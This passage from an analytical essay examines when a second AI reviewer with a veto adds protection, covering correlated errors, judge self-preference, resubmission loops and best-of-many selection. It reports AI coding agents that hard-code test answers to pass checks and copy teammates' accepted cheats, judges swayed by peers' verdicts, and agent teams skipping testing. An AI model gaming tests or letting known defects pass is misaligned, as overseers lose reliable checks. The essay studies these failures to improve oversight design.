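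Four-fifths of the extra cost is the developer's time, so cutting false alarms would save much more than switching to a cheaper model. The share of defective programs matters even more, because another reviewer helps a team much less when few of its programs are defective. The share in this example is about 11%. If it were 1%, the same seven readings would catch only about two more defective programs, raise about 116 false alarms, and cost around $1,500 per extra catch.

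Instead of adding another reading, a team can have the AI review more carefully. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 changes to Django, a Python tool for building websites. All the changes had passed the standard tests, but 55 of them were wrong. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at its low effort setting and 45% at its high one. That 22-point improvement from a single reading is slightly larger than the 19 points Dong got from seven additional readings, although the tasks were very different. The false alarm rate was also modest. Across all models and settings, 27 of the 315 reviews of correct changes were false alarms. A team should probably raise the effort setting before it adds reviewers.

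Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes at every setting. But for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, Shen and colleagues found that the task description may not have required what the failing test checked. Dong's undetermined programs raise the same problem. If the customer never cared about the behavior, catching the "defect" is worth nothing, and a useful catch costs more than the table shows.

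### A test for two particular reviewers

Results for one pair of reviewers may not hold for another. To test whether reviewer B catches defects that reviewer A misses, a team can plant defects in programs, give B the programs that A approved, and count only the planted defects that B points out. The team has to hide A's verdicts from B.

B's catch rate on A's misses is the number of catches divided by the number of programs B reviewed. Multiplying this rate by A's miss rate gives the added catch. Song's data already have this form. The second Opus review caught 8 of the 94 errors that the first had missed, or about 9%, and GPT-5.4 caught 31%. Even allowing for chance, the Opus rate is too high for full absorption.

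If B catches nothing, its true catch rate r on A's misses may still be above zero. The chance of no catches in n independent attempts is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, which is therefore the approximate 95% upper bound on r.

| Defects that A missed and B also missed | B's catch rate could still be as high as | Known defects needed, if A misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 50 |
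| 30 | 9.5% | 150 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,500 |

If reviewer A misses 20% of defects and reviewer B catches none of 100 defects that A missed, B could still raise the share of all defects caught by up to 0.6 percentage points. The test takes longer when A is better, because finding 100 defects that A misses requires more known bugs. The chip reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* missed one bug in 18, so testing B against such a reviewer would require about 1,800 known bugs.

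The attempts also have to be independent, and repeated reviews of the same defect aren't. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, reviewed eight pieces of code with planted defects three times each under several set-ups. The three repeats gave the same result for 21 of the 32 combinations of code and set-up. One set-up seemed to beat another convincingly (p = 0.017) when Kwon treated the 24 reviews under each set-up as separate evidence, but p rose to 0.0625 when the eight pieces of code were the units. In the same study, a second pass added two catches in 24 under one set-up and three in 24 under another, all on the same piece of code. If it had added none, the upper bound on the catch rate would have been 12% with 24 independent attempts, but 31% with only eight.

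Planted defects may also be too easy to catch. Over eight readings, Dong's auditor blocked 90 of 92 programs with a planted defect but only 33 of 110 with naturally occurring defects. *RTLReviewBench* found the same tendency on identical chip designs, where the models missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 real ones. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), the reviewers' F1 score fell by 92% from planted bugs to real ones. If A catches nearly every planted defect, few are left to test B on, and those may not resemble the defects that A misses in practice. Bugs that users reported and programmers later fixed make a better test, provided the reviewers did not see the fixes in training.

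To find out whether B is fully absorbed, a team has to repeat the exercise with sound programs and count how many B blocks after A approves them. Someone should read B's objections, because some of the programs may have defects after all. In one of Dong's experiments, the auditor objected to 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be free of errors. Eight of the 12 objections correctly identified mistakes in how Dong had put the reports together.

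Measuring how much A and B agree can't replace the test. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) illustrates why with an example in which three AI reviewers pick 200 of the 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and human experts check those 200 and accept 120. The reviewers may have found every acceptable paper or as few as 13% of them, depending on how many of the 800 unchecked papers are acceptable. If experts checked 192 of those 800, they could estimate the share of the 800 that is acceptable to within five percentage points.

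The same example gives a shortcut for estimating how much another run of the same model would add. Of the 120 accepted papers, 90 had been picked by only one of the three reviewers. A fourth reviewer should find at most 90/3, or 30, new ones on average if it is interchangeable with the others, as another run of the same model would be. In Dong's experiment, 17 of the defective programs had been blocked by exactly one of the eight readings, so a ninth reading should catch at most 17/8, or about two more of the 110.

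## Whether shared objectives or visible verdicts cancel the second check

A reviewer blocks a defective program only if it notices the defect and then objects to it. Most experiments on AI review record only the verdict, so they don't show whether a reviewer missed a defect or saw it and let it pass. A building inspector, for example, may notice a missing fire door and sign the form anyway because the developer pays him. Hiring a second inspector on the same terms won't get the door fitted, no matter how good he is at spotting defects.

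Tsebelis counts players with the same objective as one player, whatever that objective is. For catching defects, it matters whether the shared objective is the right one. If two reviewers both want what their employer wants, as both chambers in Rogers's model want good laws, each objects to every defect it notices, and the second helps whenever it notices one the first missed. If they share an objective that favors a certain kind of defect, both approve such defects even when they notice them, so the second reviewer adds no protection against that kind, even if the two notice quite different things.

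### Reviewers rewarded for passing tests

Suppose a company trains two reviewers by rewarding each one when its verdict matches the results of tests the company later runs on the program. Of 100 defective programs, 70 have ordinary bugs that will make a test fail. The other 30 cheat by detecting the test inputs and returning the expected answers without solving the problem, so they will pass. Each reviewer independently notices 60% of each kind of defect, but objects only to those that will make a test fail.

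| | Ordinary bugs (70) | Cheats (30) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer notices | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| At least one of two notices | 58.8 | 25.2 | 84 |
| One reviewer blocks | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Two reviewers block | 58.8 | 0 | 58.8 |

What the two reviewers notice is uncorrelated, but their errors over all 100 programs have a correlation of about 0.31 because both always approve the cheats. A team that measured 0.31 would expect a second reviewer to be useful. It is useful for ordinary bugs, but it is fully absorbed as a detector of cheats.

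Reviewers that notice the cheats and approve them give the same verdicts as reviewers with a shared blind spot, but the remedy is different. A more capable model would notice more of the cheats and still approve them. Changing the reward so that the reviewers object to cheating would let the same two models block about 25 of the 30. To find out which problem it has, the team can ask the reviewers to describe what each program does without giving a verdict. This works only if training hasn't also taught them to leave the cheating out of their descriptions.

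Rewarding approvals has a similar effect. Suppose a reviewer earns 1 point for each approval and loses 10 points if a user later discovers a defect in the program. If the chance of discovery is q, approving a program with a known defect earns 1 − 10q points on average, while blocking it earns nothing. The reviewer therefore does best by approving the program whenever q is below 10%. Ten reviewers with this reward would all let the same subtle defects through. If the penalty were 50 points, a reviewer would object to any defect it noticed with more than a 2% chance of discovery. Changing one reviewer's reward could therefore do more good than adding nine reviewers.

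Krishna and Morgan (2001) find a similar result for advisers in *A Model Of Expertise*, where a decision maker consults experts who have perfect information but their own interests. A single expert withholds much of what they know. Adding a second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. The experts never make mistakes, so the shared bias alone makes the second one useless. These experts give advice and hold no veto, but the result supports choosing reviewers with different incentives when the incentives can't all be right.

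### Do AI reviewers favor their own output?

A model's preference for its own work would be one such shared objective. If a model writes a program and two other runs of the same model review it, both might judge it leniently.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models acting as judges favor their own writing, and that models better at recognizing their own text favor it more. But a strong model may prefer its own text because the text is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated bias from justified preference using mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers. Each of eleven models compared its own answers with those of seven other models.

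Most of the preference was justified. When the large model Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Such cases were few because the model was rarely wrong, yet they are the cases for which a team needs a reviewer. Judges made this mistake less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

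A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may be showing favoritism, or it may simply believe the answer. To distinguish the two, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge liked that one less. Usually the difference was small. When they repeated four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and by Chen, this baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On a reading test, a small Llama model gave 33.5% of its vote to its own inferior answers, but even more to other models' inferior answers. Some favoritism remained, including about 23 percentage points for a Gemma model answering open-ended questions.

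Most of an AI reviewer's apparent preference for its own work seems to be ordinary error on hard questions. Hiding the author's name won't prevent such errors, but using a model that can answer the question might.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a setting closer to a reviewer's veto. Twelve judges looked at one output at a time and decided whether it met a specific requirement, such as passing a certain test. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as an unrelated model's. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and indistinguishable from 1 for the largest Gemma model. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its large ratio comes from a small number of errors.

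Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists after they control for task difficulty and judge quality. But a misunderstanding that affects GPT-5 as both writer and judge would produce the same pattern. On a separate instruction-following test, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias without removing it.

AI judges can also favor answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons. They held the family that wrote the answer fixed and changed the judge, so that a strong family wouldn't look biased for recognizing its own good work. Judges from the writer's family gave its answers 6.7 percentage points more support on average than other judges did. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to it, and accounting for this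 reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The shared objective may therefore partly be a preference for predictable text.

Judges' preference for systems of their own family can disappear when the question is narrower. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the judges decided whether a review had found a particular planted error, and they did not favor reviewing systems of their own family enough to inflate the results.

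A mild bias toward keeping quiet reduces the share of defects blocked but doesn't cause absorption. Suppose two reviewers each independently notice 60% of defects and keep quiet about a tenth of those they notice. Each then blocks 54% of defects, and together they block 78.8% instead of 84%. The second reviewer adds 24.8 percentage points, slightly more than the 24 it would add with no bias, because the first leaves more for it to catch. The second reviewer becomes nearly useless for a kind of defect only when reviewers keep quiet about almost every defect of that kind.

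### Agents that copy accepted cheating

Reviewers may also pick up a wrong objective from what they see in a shared workspace. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in AI coding agents, using 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task. An agent could therefore fail the test honestly, report it, or cheat to make it pass.

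Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single sentence could also shift the objective without an example to copy. When Vaid told single agents that a submission is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat.

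These agents were writing programs, and the results can't simply be transferred to reviewers. One of the experiments suggests the opposite of a shared wrong objective. Vaid had GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the workers, review the cheats. It approved only 1 of 172. A model that often cheats when its task is to produce a program can thus reject cheating almost every time when its task is to review one. Two runs with the same weights needn't act on the same objective, because their instructions also matter. (The cheats were fairly obvious, however, since many named specific test inputs.)

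The rejections only partly protected the other workers. Of the 172 who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled as rejected, 59 also cheated. The timing of an objection also mattered. After a teammate warned about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed no verdict on the earlier cheat, but 82% did if it showed the cheat as accepted. Vaid didn't test whether seeing an earlier reviewer's approval of a cheat makes a later reviewer more lenient.

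### When reviewers can see earlier verdicts

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested how seeing other verdicts influences reviewers. Six open models decided whether items from six collections, such as requests to a chatbot, were safe or unsafe. Each model judged every item alone, then again after reading a message in which six made-up peers either all gave the wrong answer or all abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models called it unsafe.

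| | Judging alone | Peers abstain | Peers give the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe items flagged, average model | 36.4% | 56.5% | 87.5% |
| Safe items flagged, panel | 21.6% | 43.0% | 100% |
| Unsafe items missed, average model | not compared | 8.2% | 22.1% |
| Unsafe items missed, panel | not compared | 6.3% | 7.7% |

When the peers abstained, the panel made fewer false alarms than its average member. When the peers wrongly called safe items unsafe, the panel flagged all of them, including a question about how to gut a fish, and so did worse than one of its own members working alone. False alarms rose much more than misses because most of the models were easier to sway toward "unsafe" than toward "safe". They switched to "unsafe" in 75.3% of the cases where the peers disagreed with them in that direction, but to "safe" in only 16.8% of the opposite cases.

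The consequences are different under the any-veto rule, which Hu and Qu did not test. If a reviewer with a veto objects, the work is already blocked. Later reviewers who copy the objection don't change the outcome, though they can make a false alarm look well supported. An objection from someone without a veto can still make the reviewers block sound work. Copying an approval, however, weakens detection. Suppose a second reviewer, working alone, would block 24 of every 100 defective programs that the first had approved. If seeing the approval made it drop 16.8% of its objections, it would still block about 20. If it dropped all of them, it would be fully absorbed, even though it might have found all 24 defects on its own.

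Some models come close to that. Hu and Qu also showed the models a message in which a single senior authority called an unsafe item safe. Qwen2.5-7B then reversed 99.4% of its correct verdicts and a small Llama model reversed 75.8%, while two other models reversed none. A panel that included either of the models that reversed none would keep a working veto. The peers were lines of text, not live reviewers, and most of the models were small, but newer models could also be swayed. GPT-5.4 mini switched from "safe" to "unsafe" on 12% to 58% of items, depending on the collection, after six peers wrongly called them unsafe.

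### Relying on the next reviewer

A reviewer may also do less because it knows that another will follow. In Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?*, a former head of a university department recalls that documents sent to a series of offices for approval sometimes came back with glaring errors because everyone had assumed somebody else would read them carefully. He calls this informational free riding and argues that it can make several reviewers worse than one, in a legislature as well as a university.

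A simple model shows how several reviewers can do worse. Suppose careful reading costs a reviewer c in effort, one careful reading is enough to catch the defect, and every reviewer gains b if somebody catches it. A lone reviewer reads carefully whenever b is greater than c. With n reviewers who can't coordinate, each is tempted to skip the work if another will probably do it. Let q be the probability that a reviewer skips. Reading gains b − c for certain, and skipping gains b unless all the others skip too, which has probability qⁿ⁻¹. The two choices are equally good when

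b × qⁿ⁻¹ = c

At this value of q, nobody has a reason to change. With c at 30% of b, the model gives these results:

| Reviewers | Chance that a given reviewer skips | Chance that all skip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 9% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 5 | 74% | 22% |
| 10 | 87% | 26% |

In the model, each added reviewer makes it more likely that nobody reads the document. The model makes strong assumptions, namely that people care only about the outcome and their own effort, and that one careful reader never misses anything. Real organizations can counteract free riding. In *Free Riding in State Legislatures*, Rogers (2002) derived the predictions that free riding grows with the size of a chamber and that committees and staff can reduce it, and found data from 23 American states consistent with them.

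AI reviewers needn't weigh effort in this way, but they may still check less carefully when their instructions mention other reviewers. Suppose a lone reviewer misses 20% of defects and two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.4. By the earlier formula, if each of the two misses a share m of defects, the share missed by both is 0.6m² + 0.4m. This equals 20% when m is one-third. If having a partner raises each reviewer's miss rate above one-third, the pair lets more defects through than the lone reviewer.

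Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) that AI agents check less in teams. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with two older or smaller ones.

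Srinivasan and colleagues then added reviewers who could veto each programmer's part, which needed their approval to count as finished. The researchers tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, and review by the manager, each with ordinary instructions and with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap.

Three behaviors recorded in the agents' work may explain why. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to fix it if they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these behaviors. They call this diffusion of responsibility, the term psychologists use when bystanders each leave an emergency to the others. But the team's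 work was also divided into parts, so the presence of other agents was not the only difference from working alone. Part of the gap may also reflect how agents chose between catching nearly every case and staying within the cost limit in their instructions, since no program could do both. In a second task, a news recommender, the gaps were mostly smaller, and the same three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

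### Separate contexts and a named owner

A defender of second reviewers can reply that these failures come from how teams are organized, and that organizing them better would restore the check. Wilson's argument for two chambers already depended on their deliberating separately. According to Law & Liberty's *Centinel's Argument Against Bicameralism*, his pseudonymous contemporary Centinel had opposed two chambers because they could blame each other, leaving citizens unsure whom to hold responsible.

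AI reviewers are easy to keep apart. A team can start each one in a fresh session with the program and its documentation but no earlier verdicts. This removes the kind of message that misled Hu and Qu's panel, though Hu and Qu didn't test it as a remedy. Telling models afterward to think independently recovered only 44% of the changed verdicts in the one model with enough cases to measure.

Separation won't always bring a large gain. Song compared reviews in a fresh session with reviews in the session that had produced the work, and the fresh ones scored only 1.5 points higher on F1, a difference that could be chance. That comparison tested the effect of seeing the work being written, and seeing another reviewer's approval may do more damage. In an earlier pilot that Song describes, AI agents in a chain could read the conclusions of the agents before them, and the later agents merely confirmed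 the earlier decisions. Song cautions against relying on that report.

The evidence for naming someone responsible is better. Srinivasan and colleagues made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. They also had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. With both measures, the sepsis teams did about as well as single agents on every model. The recommender teams came within a few points of single agents, except on one model, where an 8-point gap remained. The lead mainly restored testing and fixing, while the document seems to have made the programmers more cautious. However, a safety lead can do more than a reviewer with only a veto, and all the agents were Claude models.

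Neither separate sessions nor a named lead corrects a wrong objective. If the reviewers and the lead are all rewarded for agreeing with the tests, they will approve the same cheats. When reviewers are rewarded for catching defects, a team can measure the effect of visible verdicts by giving reviewer B known defects that reviewer A missed, once with A's approval attached and once without, in separate sessions. If B catches 30 of 100 such defects when it reads alone and 12 when it knows that A approved, the team can catch 18 more by hiding A's approval.

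## What happens when work is revised or selected until reviewers approve

In Tsebelis's model, a veto player who rejects a proposal once will reject it again, because neither his ideal point nor the status quo has changed. An AI reviewer, however, can object to a program in one run and approve it in the next. This difference hardly matters if each program is reviewed once, but it matters a great deal if a defect gets repeated chances to pass review. That happens when an objection sends the program back for revision until every reviewer approves, or when a team produces many versions and keeps the one its reviewers rate highest.

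### Ten rounds with the same defect

Suppose every revision of a program leaves the same defect in place, perhaps because the AI that wrote the program misunderstands the objection and changes something else. Two reviewers each have an independent 60% chance of catching the defect every time they read the program. Both miss it in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of rounds, so the program has an 84% chance of being blocked in any one round and a 0.84¹⁰ = 17.5% chance of being blocked in all of the first ten. The defect therefore gets through within ten rounds 82.5% of the time.

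This assumes that each reading is independent of the other reviewer and of earlier readings, and that objections do not carry over from one round to the next.

Now suppose that a reviewer's verdicts are fixed, so it still catches 60% of defects, but always the same 60%. The other 40% get through whether there is one round or ten. If a second fixed reviewer also catches 60%, and its misses are unrelated to the first one's, 16% of defects get past both, however many rounds there are.

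| Rounds allowed | One random reviewer | Two random reviewers | One fixed reviewer | Two fixed reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16% | 40% | 16% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 40.7% | 40% | 16% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 82.5% | 40% | 16% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 96.9% | 40% | 16% |

A team that tested each reviewer once would measure a 60% catch rate whether verdicts were fixed or random, so it couldn't tell which they were. With fixed verdicts, the second reviewer stops another 24 defects in 100, regardless of the number of rounds. With random verdicts, it stops 24 more in one round, 38 more over three rounds, 17 more over ten and 3 more over twenty.

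The 82.5% figure is a worst case, because most revisions are attempts to fix the problem. If each blocked round has a 50% chance of removing the defect, and rounds continue until both reviewers approve, the defect gets through 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5) = 28% of the time. If the chance of a repair is 80%, this falls to 19%, slightly above the 16% for a single round. If the chance is only 10%, the defect gets through 66% of the time.

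### Keeping objections open

A simple fix for the leak is to keep each objection open until someone confirms that the defect is gone or was never there. If either reviewer catches the defect in the first round, the program then stays blocked for as long as the defect remains. Only the 16% that both reviewers miss at the start can get through, so ten rounds let through no more defective programs than one.

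The drawback of keeping objections open is that false alarms stay open too. If each attempt gets a fresh review instead, a sound program that receives a false alarm will probably pass on its next try. With open objections, a person or a test has to dismiss the false alarm, and each valid objection dismissed by mistake lets a defect through.

Some teams might send a revised program only to the reviewer that objected. Earlier approvals then stand while the objector reviews again, so a defect gets through once each reviewer has missed it, even if they miss it in different rounds. With two random reviewers, this happens within three rounds 61% of the time, compared with 41% if both start afresh each round. When approvals carry over, the defect gets through within ten rounds 98.8% of the time.

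Real review loops fall somewhere between these rules. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, examined the logs of projects in which an AI reviewer checked specifications, plans and task lists. Of the 51 repeat reviews, six found blocking problems after a report that listed none. But the work had changed in between, so the earlier review may not have missed these problems. Some of the repeat reviews also received summaries of earlier findings, so they weren't independent of the earlier reviews.

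### Are real verdicts fixed or random?

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses a model like Eckhardt and Lee's, in which each answer has its own probability of acceptance. The two extremes are fixed verdicts, where every probability is 0 or 1, and the random reviewers above, where every defect has the same probability of getting through.

Most verdicts seem to be close to fixed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge how honestly AI agents had reported incomplete work. Opus gave the same verdict all eight times in 705 of 774 cases (91%). Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had AI judges compare pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% of its verdicts between runs overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13% on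 one of the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. At temperature 1, which adds randomness, two small OpenAI models in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had flip rates averaging near 14%. They gave the same verdict every time on many questions and split almost evenly on others.

These judges compared or classified answers, and results may be less stable when reviewers look for defects. In Dong's experiment, about half of the defective programs that Terra blocked drew an objection in only one of the eight readings. Any of those programs would probably pass if someone resubmitted it unchanged.

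When work is resubmitted until reviewers approve it, even a few unstable verdicts can let more defects through. Suppose a model always catches 55 of 100 defects, always misses 35, and catches each of the other 10 half the time. One reading lets through 40 on average. Ten rounds let through about 45, because almost every uncertain defect is missed at least once. Adding a second run of the same model stops 2.5 more defects on average in a single round, but only about 0.6 more over ten.

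### Starting again instead of revising

A pipeline can also throw away a rejected program and have the AI write a new one. The defect then disappears with the program, so repeated attempts needn't wear down the reviewers. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the result for a writer that keeps trying until all t checks accept. Let ε be the share of attempts that are defective, a the chance that a check accepts a defective one, and r the chance that it rejects a sound one. The odds that the accepted program is defective are

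ε/(1 − ε) × (a/(1 − r))ᵗ

Suppose 20% of attempts are defective, and each reviewer independently approves 40% of defective programs and 95% of sound ones. With one reviewer, 9.5% of accepted programs are defective. With two, 4.2% are defective, and the writer needs 1.33 attempts on average. Each further reviewer multiplies the odds that an accepted program is defective by 0.42, no matter how many attempts the writer makes.

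The formula holds only if attempts are independent and checks err independently. If the writer makes the same mistake on a task every time, starting again is no different from resubmitting the old program.

Replacing rejected work with a fresh attempt doesn't make the reviewers more accurate. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that resampling can't lower the rate at which an imperfect check accepts wrong answers, so accuracy has a ceiling whatever the budget. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

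Answers that pass on a retry may also be more likely to be wrong than those that pass the first time, because the tasks that need retries tend to be harder. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) gave two small models 72 tasks and let them retry only when an answer failed the visible checks. For the model Ornith, 17 of the 54 first answers that passed the checks (31%) later failed the final tests, compared with 8 of the 15 retries that passed (53%). For Gemma, the figures were 9 of 49 (18%) and 2 of 13 (15%), so only Ornith fits the pattern, and the samples are small.

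### Picking the best of a hundred

A team can generate many candidates, have reviewers score each one, and keep the one with the highest average score, instead of stopping at the first approval. The winner tends to be good, but it also tends to be one the reviewers overrate. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) study how far extra reviewers protect against this. Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of improving the work.

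They write each reviewer's score as the candidate's true quality plus an error. In the simplest case, reviewer j's error is c + uⱼ. The shared part c is the same for every reviewer, as when all of them overrate long answers. The individual part uⱼ belongs to one reviewer and is independent of the others. Averaging J scores leaves c untouched, while the individual parts partly cancel. If each reviewer's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

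v = ρ + (1 − ρ)/J

which is 1 divided by the effective number of votes. More reviewers shrink only the second term.

With K candidates, the expected overstatement of the winner, meaning its average score minus its true quality, is at most √(2v log K), where log is the natural logarithm. The proof is short. Let zₖ be the average error on candidate k, and let λ be any positive number. The exponential of λ times the largest error is no greater than the sum of the exponentials of all the λzₖ. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, that sum is at most K × exp(λ²v/2) on average. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

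expected largest error ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates.

The table uses K = 100 and ρ = 0.4, with values in units of one reviewer's standard deviation. The last column gives the exact expectation in an easy case, where quality also has variance 1 and everything is normally distributed and independent across candidates.

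| Reviewers | v | Upper bound on expected overstatement | Expected overstatement in the normal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.03 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 2.54 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 2.25 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 0.40 | 1.92 | 0.85 |

Four reviewers lower the bound by about a quarter, and an unlimited number lowers it by only 37%. Choosing among 100 candidates with four reviewers has the same bound as choosing among about 13 with one. The bound keeps growing as the number of candidates increases. With 10,000 candidates it is 2.71 even with unlimited reviewers, which is higher than with 100 candidates and four reviewers.

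These are upper bounds, and the normal case shows how loose they can be. They also hold only if errors behave during the search as they did when they were measured. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to a writer that adapts its proposals to earlier scores, but only if, given everything the writer has seen, the errors still average zero and their tails stay within the same limit. A writer that has learned that reviewers like confident language will violate that condition.

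Averaging, like a majority vote but unlike the any-veto rule, can override a lone objector. A program that scores 9, 9, 9 and 2 averages 7.25 and may well win. Ranking candidates by their lowest score is the closest equivalent of a veto. That score equals quality plus the shared error c plus the lowest individual error, so a candidate can't win by badly fooling just one reviewer, but the shared error remains in full.

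### Why the scores don't reveal the shared error

Suppose three reviewers give an essay 8, 8 and 9. The essay may deserve about 8, or it may deserve 5 and all three reviewers overrate it by about 3 points because of its confident tone. The scores are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that adding any amount to a candidate's quality and subtracting the same amount from every reviewer's error leaves every score unchanged.

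Disagreement among the reviewers doesn't show how much the shared part of their scores varies, because it depends only on the individual parts. With four reviewers and ρ = 0.4, the average squared distance between a score and the panel's mean is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. If the variance of the shared part rose from 0.4 to 4, this figure would still be 0.45, although the panel would be much less reliable.

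The team therefore needs an outside measure of quality, such as a test or a human grader. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model both revises essays and scores them. People score the essays by the same criteria, and a widening gap between the two sets of scores counts as reward hacking.

If a team compares its reviewers with one stronger AI judge, that judge's mistakes look exactly like an error shared by all the reviewers. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the panel's average error was 0.625, but measuring it against a single noisy judge gave estimates as high as 1.63. Using two judges with independent errors brought the estimate back to 0.62. Real judges may not be independent enough, or even measure the same thing. On open-ended questions, the rankings of two judges from different model families had a correlation of −0.21.

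### Experiments with reward models

The idea of combining evaluators to resist reward hacking comes from work on reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use reward models to choose among answers or to train a language model, but too much optimization against one can make the answers worse while their scores rise.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgment. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, choosing the answer with the highest average score eventually gave worse results as the number of candidates grew to 12,500. There was no such decline when they ranked each answer by the lowest of its five scores and chose the top one. This supports something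 like a veto, since one accurate model was enough to stop a bad answer from winning.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. It compared groups of reward models that shared their initial training with groups whose members had separate initial training. On a summarization task, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the unoptimized model's answers 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for a group with shared initial training and 90% for a group with separate initial training. Reviewers built on one model most resemble the group with shared initial training, which improved on the single reward model by less than the other group did. In these experiments, using the lowest score in a group generally worked less well than the other ways of combining scores.

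Even the groups of reward models with separate initial training shared weaknesses. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against one such group, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Every reward model in the group gave higher scores to these changes, so none could correct the others.

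Afrin and Shihab ran a newer test with five reward models from three families, using all 31 possible panels. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each grade-school mathematics problem, and they checked each answer for correctness. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32. Ranking answers by the full panel's average score selected a correct answer for 12 problems, ranking by its lowest score did so for 13, and ranking by the reward model that had looked best beforehand did so for 9. No method differed reliably from plain averaging.

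The panel of five made inflated scores clearly rarer than the average single reward model did, but it improved the choice of answer only slightly, choosing a correct one for 2.8 percentage points more of the problems (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The writer was very weak, with only 3% of its answers correct, so the result may not carry over to stronger models. The researchers also tried to derive a guarantee for these panels from their theory. With 80 problems for calibration, the guarantee was too loose to rule anything out, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

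### Does pressure complete the absorption?

Under enough pressure, the search will find the errors that all the reviewers share, so the remaining defects will be ones they all miss. It doesn't follow that the second reviewer stops mattering, or that partly absorbed reviewers become fully absorbed.

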